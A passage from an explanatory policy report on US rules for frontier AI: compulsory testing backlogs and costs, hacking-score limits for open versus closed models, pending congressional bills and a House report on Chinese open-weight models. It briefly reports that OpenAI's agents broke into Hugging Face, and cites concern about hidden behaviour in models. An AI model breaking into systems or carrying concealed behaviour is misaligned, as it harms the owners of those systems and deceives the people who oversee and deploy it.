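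How long approval is delayed depends mostly on how many testers the agency has. Suppose 20 models a year cross the threshold and each test takes one team 30 days, for a total of 600 days of work. Two teams could keep up, but with one team the backlog would grow by 235 days every year, and before long a developer would be waiting a year for a 30-day test. Models would be out of date before the agency approved them, and Sacks would be right. Congress could prevent this by paying for enough testers and setting a deadline.

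The cost of testing is a smaller problem for the developers that Anthropic's proposal would cover. At the rate OpenAI achieved with gpt-oss-120b, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 8.4 million chip-hours, or $17 million at $2 an hour. A million-dollar test would add about 6% to that, and a university training a much smaller model would pay nothing. The cost would matter far more if the law also required a test from everyone who fine-tuned a large model.

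The effect of a compulsory test with a power to block release would depend mostly on the standard. Heron scored 56 out of 100 for hacking, so it would pass as a closed model, for which the limit was 60, but fail as an open one, for which the limit was 52. For a model like Heron, the test would amount to a ban on publication, as opponents of SB 1047 feared. A model that scored 20 would be delayed by a month at most.

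If the limit stayed at 60 while models improved, more open releases would fail each year. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5's hacking ability in British tests. A law that treated that level of ability as too dangerous to publish would have stopped an American company from releasing a similar model, but it would not have stopped Moonshot, Kimi's Chinese developer. Sacks's point about China is hardest to answer here, because the United States would lose an open model and attackers would still have the Chinese one.

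*Just Security*, like MacCarthy, proposes making access to the American market depend on passing the tests, which would give Moonshot a commercial reason to take part. If Moonshot refused, the government could test the weights only after publication. MacCarthy hoped to include such tests in the AI safety talks that the United States and China planned for September.

Compulsory testing is therefore compatible with publishing most models, but it would probably stop the release of some of the most capable ones. Supporters would do better to say so openly. Amodei leaves the question to test results, but Congress or an agency would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable and whether an open model needs a wider safety margin.

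### Bills in Congress and the House report

Members of Congress have proposed several federal rules, and as of early December none had become law:

| Proposal | Main provisions | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill, July | The government could shut down or restrict risky models | Risk |
| FRONTIER Act, by August | A civilian agency would oversee the most advanced models | Capability |
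| Open-source AI bill, September | The government would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Release and nationality |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Developers would owe a duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models | Capability |

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the House introduced the first of these bills after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A shutdown order could have worked on OpenAI's closed model, but for published weights it would have the same limits as a recall. The open-source bill had advanced in Congress by early September, The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

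The Senate draft could change the August framework the most. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that federal courts would have a role when the government wanted to block a release. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge the decision in court and that the bill would override state AI laws. Stan also reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

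The three leading negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, hadn't published a text by mid-September. The reports name Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to qualify, but leave unclear whether the bill would exempt open weights. If it did, it would write the August framework's weakness into law and replace the California, New York and Illinois laws, which have no such exemption.

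The executive branch didn't carry out Bessent's threat over the summer. As of October, it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). House members turned their attention to the American companies that use Chinese models.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash had signed the July letter. The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it.

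The comparison works better for future versions than for current ones. A Chinese developer can stop publishing models or change the licence on its next one, as the committees say some have done for large commercial customers, but it can't switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded. The committees' stronger point is that hidden behaviour in a model may be hard to detect, and that a company may not know which of its products contain the model. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Investigators identified the model in this case, which is rare, but the account doesn't establish whether the attacker had downloaded it or used it through a service.

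The report's 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative, testing Chinese models systematically, and barring them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Government contractors would probably obey such a bar, but they would need to know where their models came from. The committees therefore also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

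A supplier can only list what it knows about. A contractor could buy software from a firm that had fine-tuned a renamed copy of Kimi K3, and both companies might be unaware that the model was Chinese.
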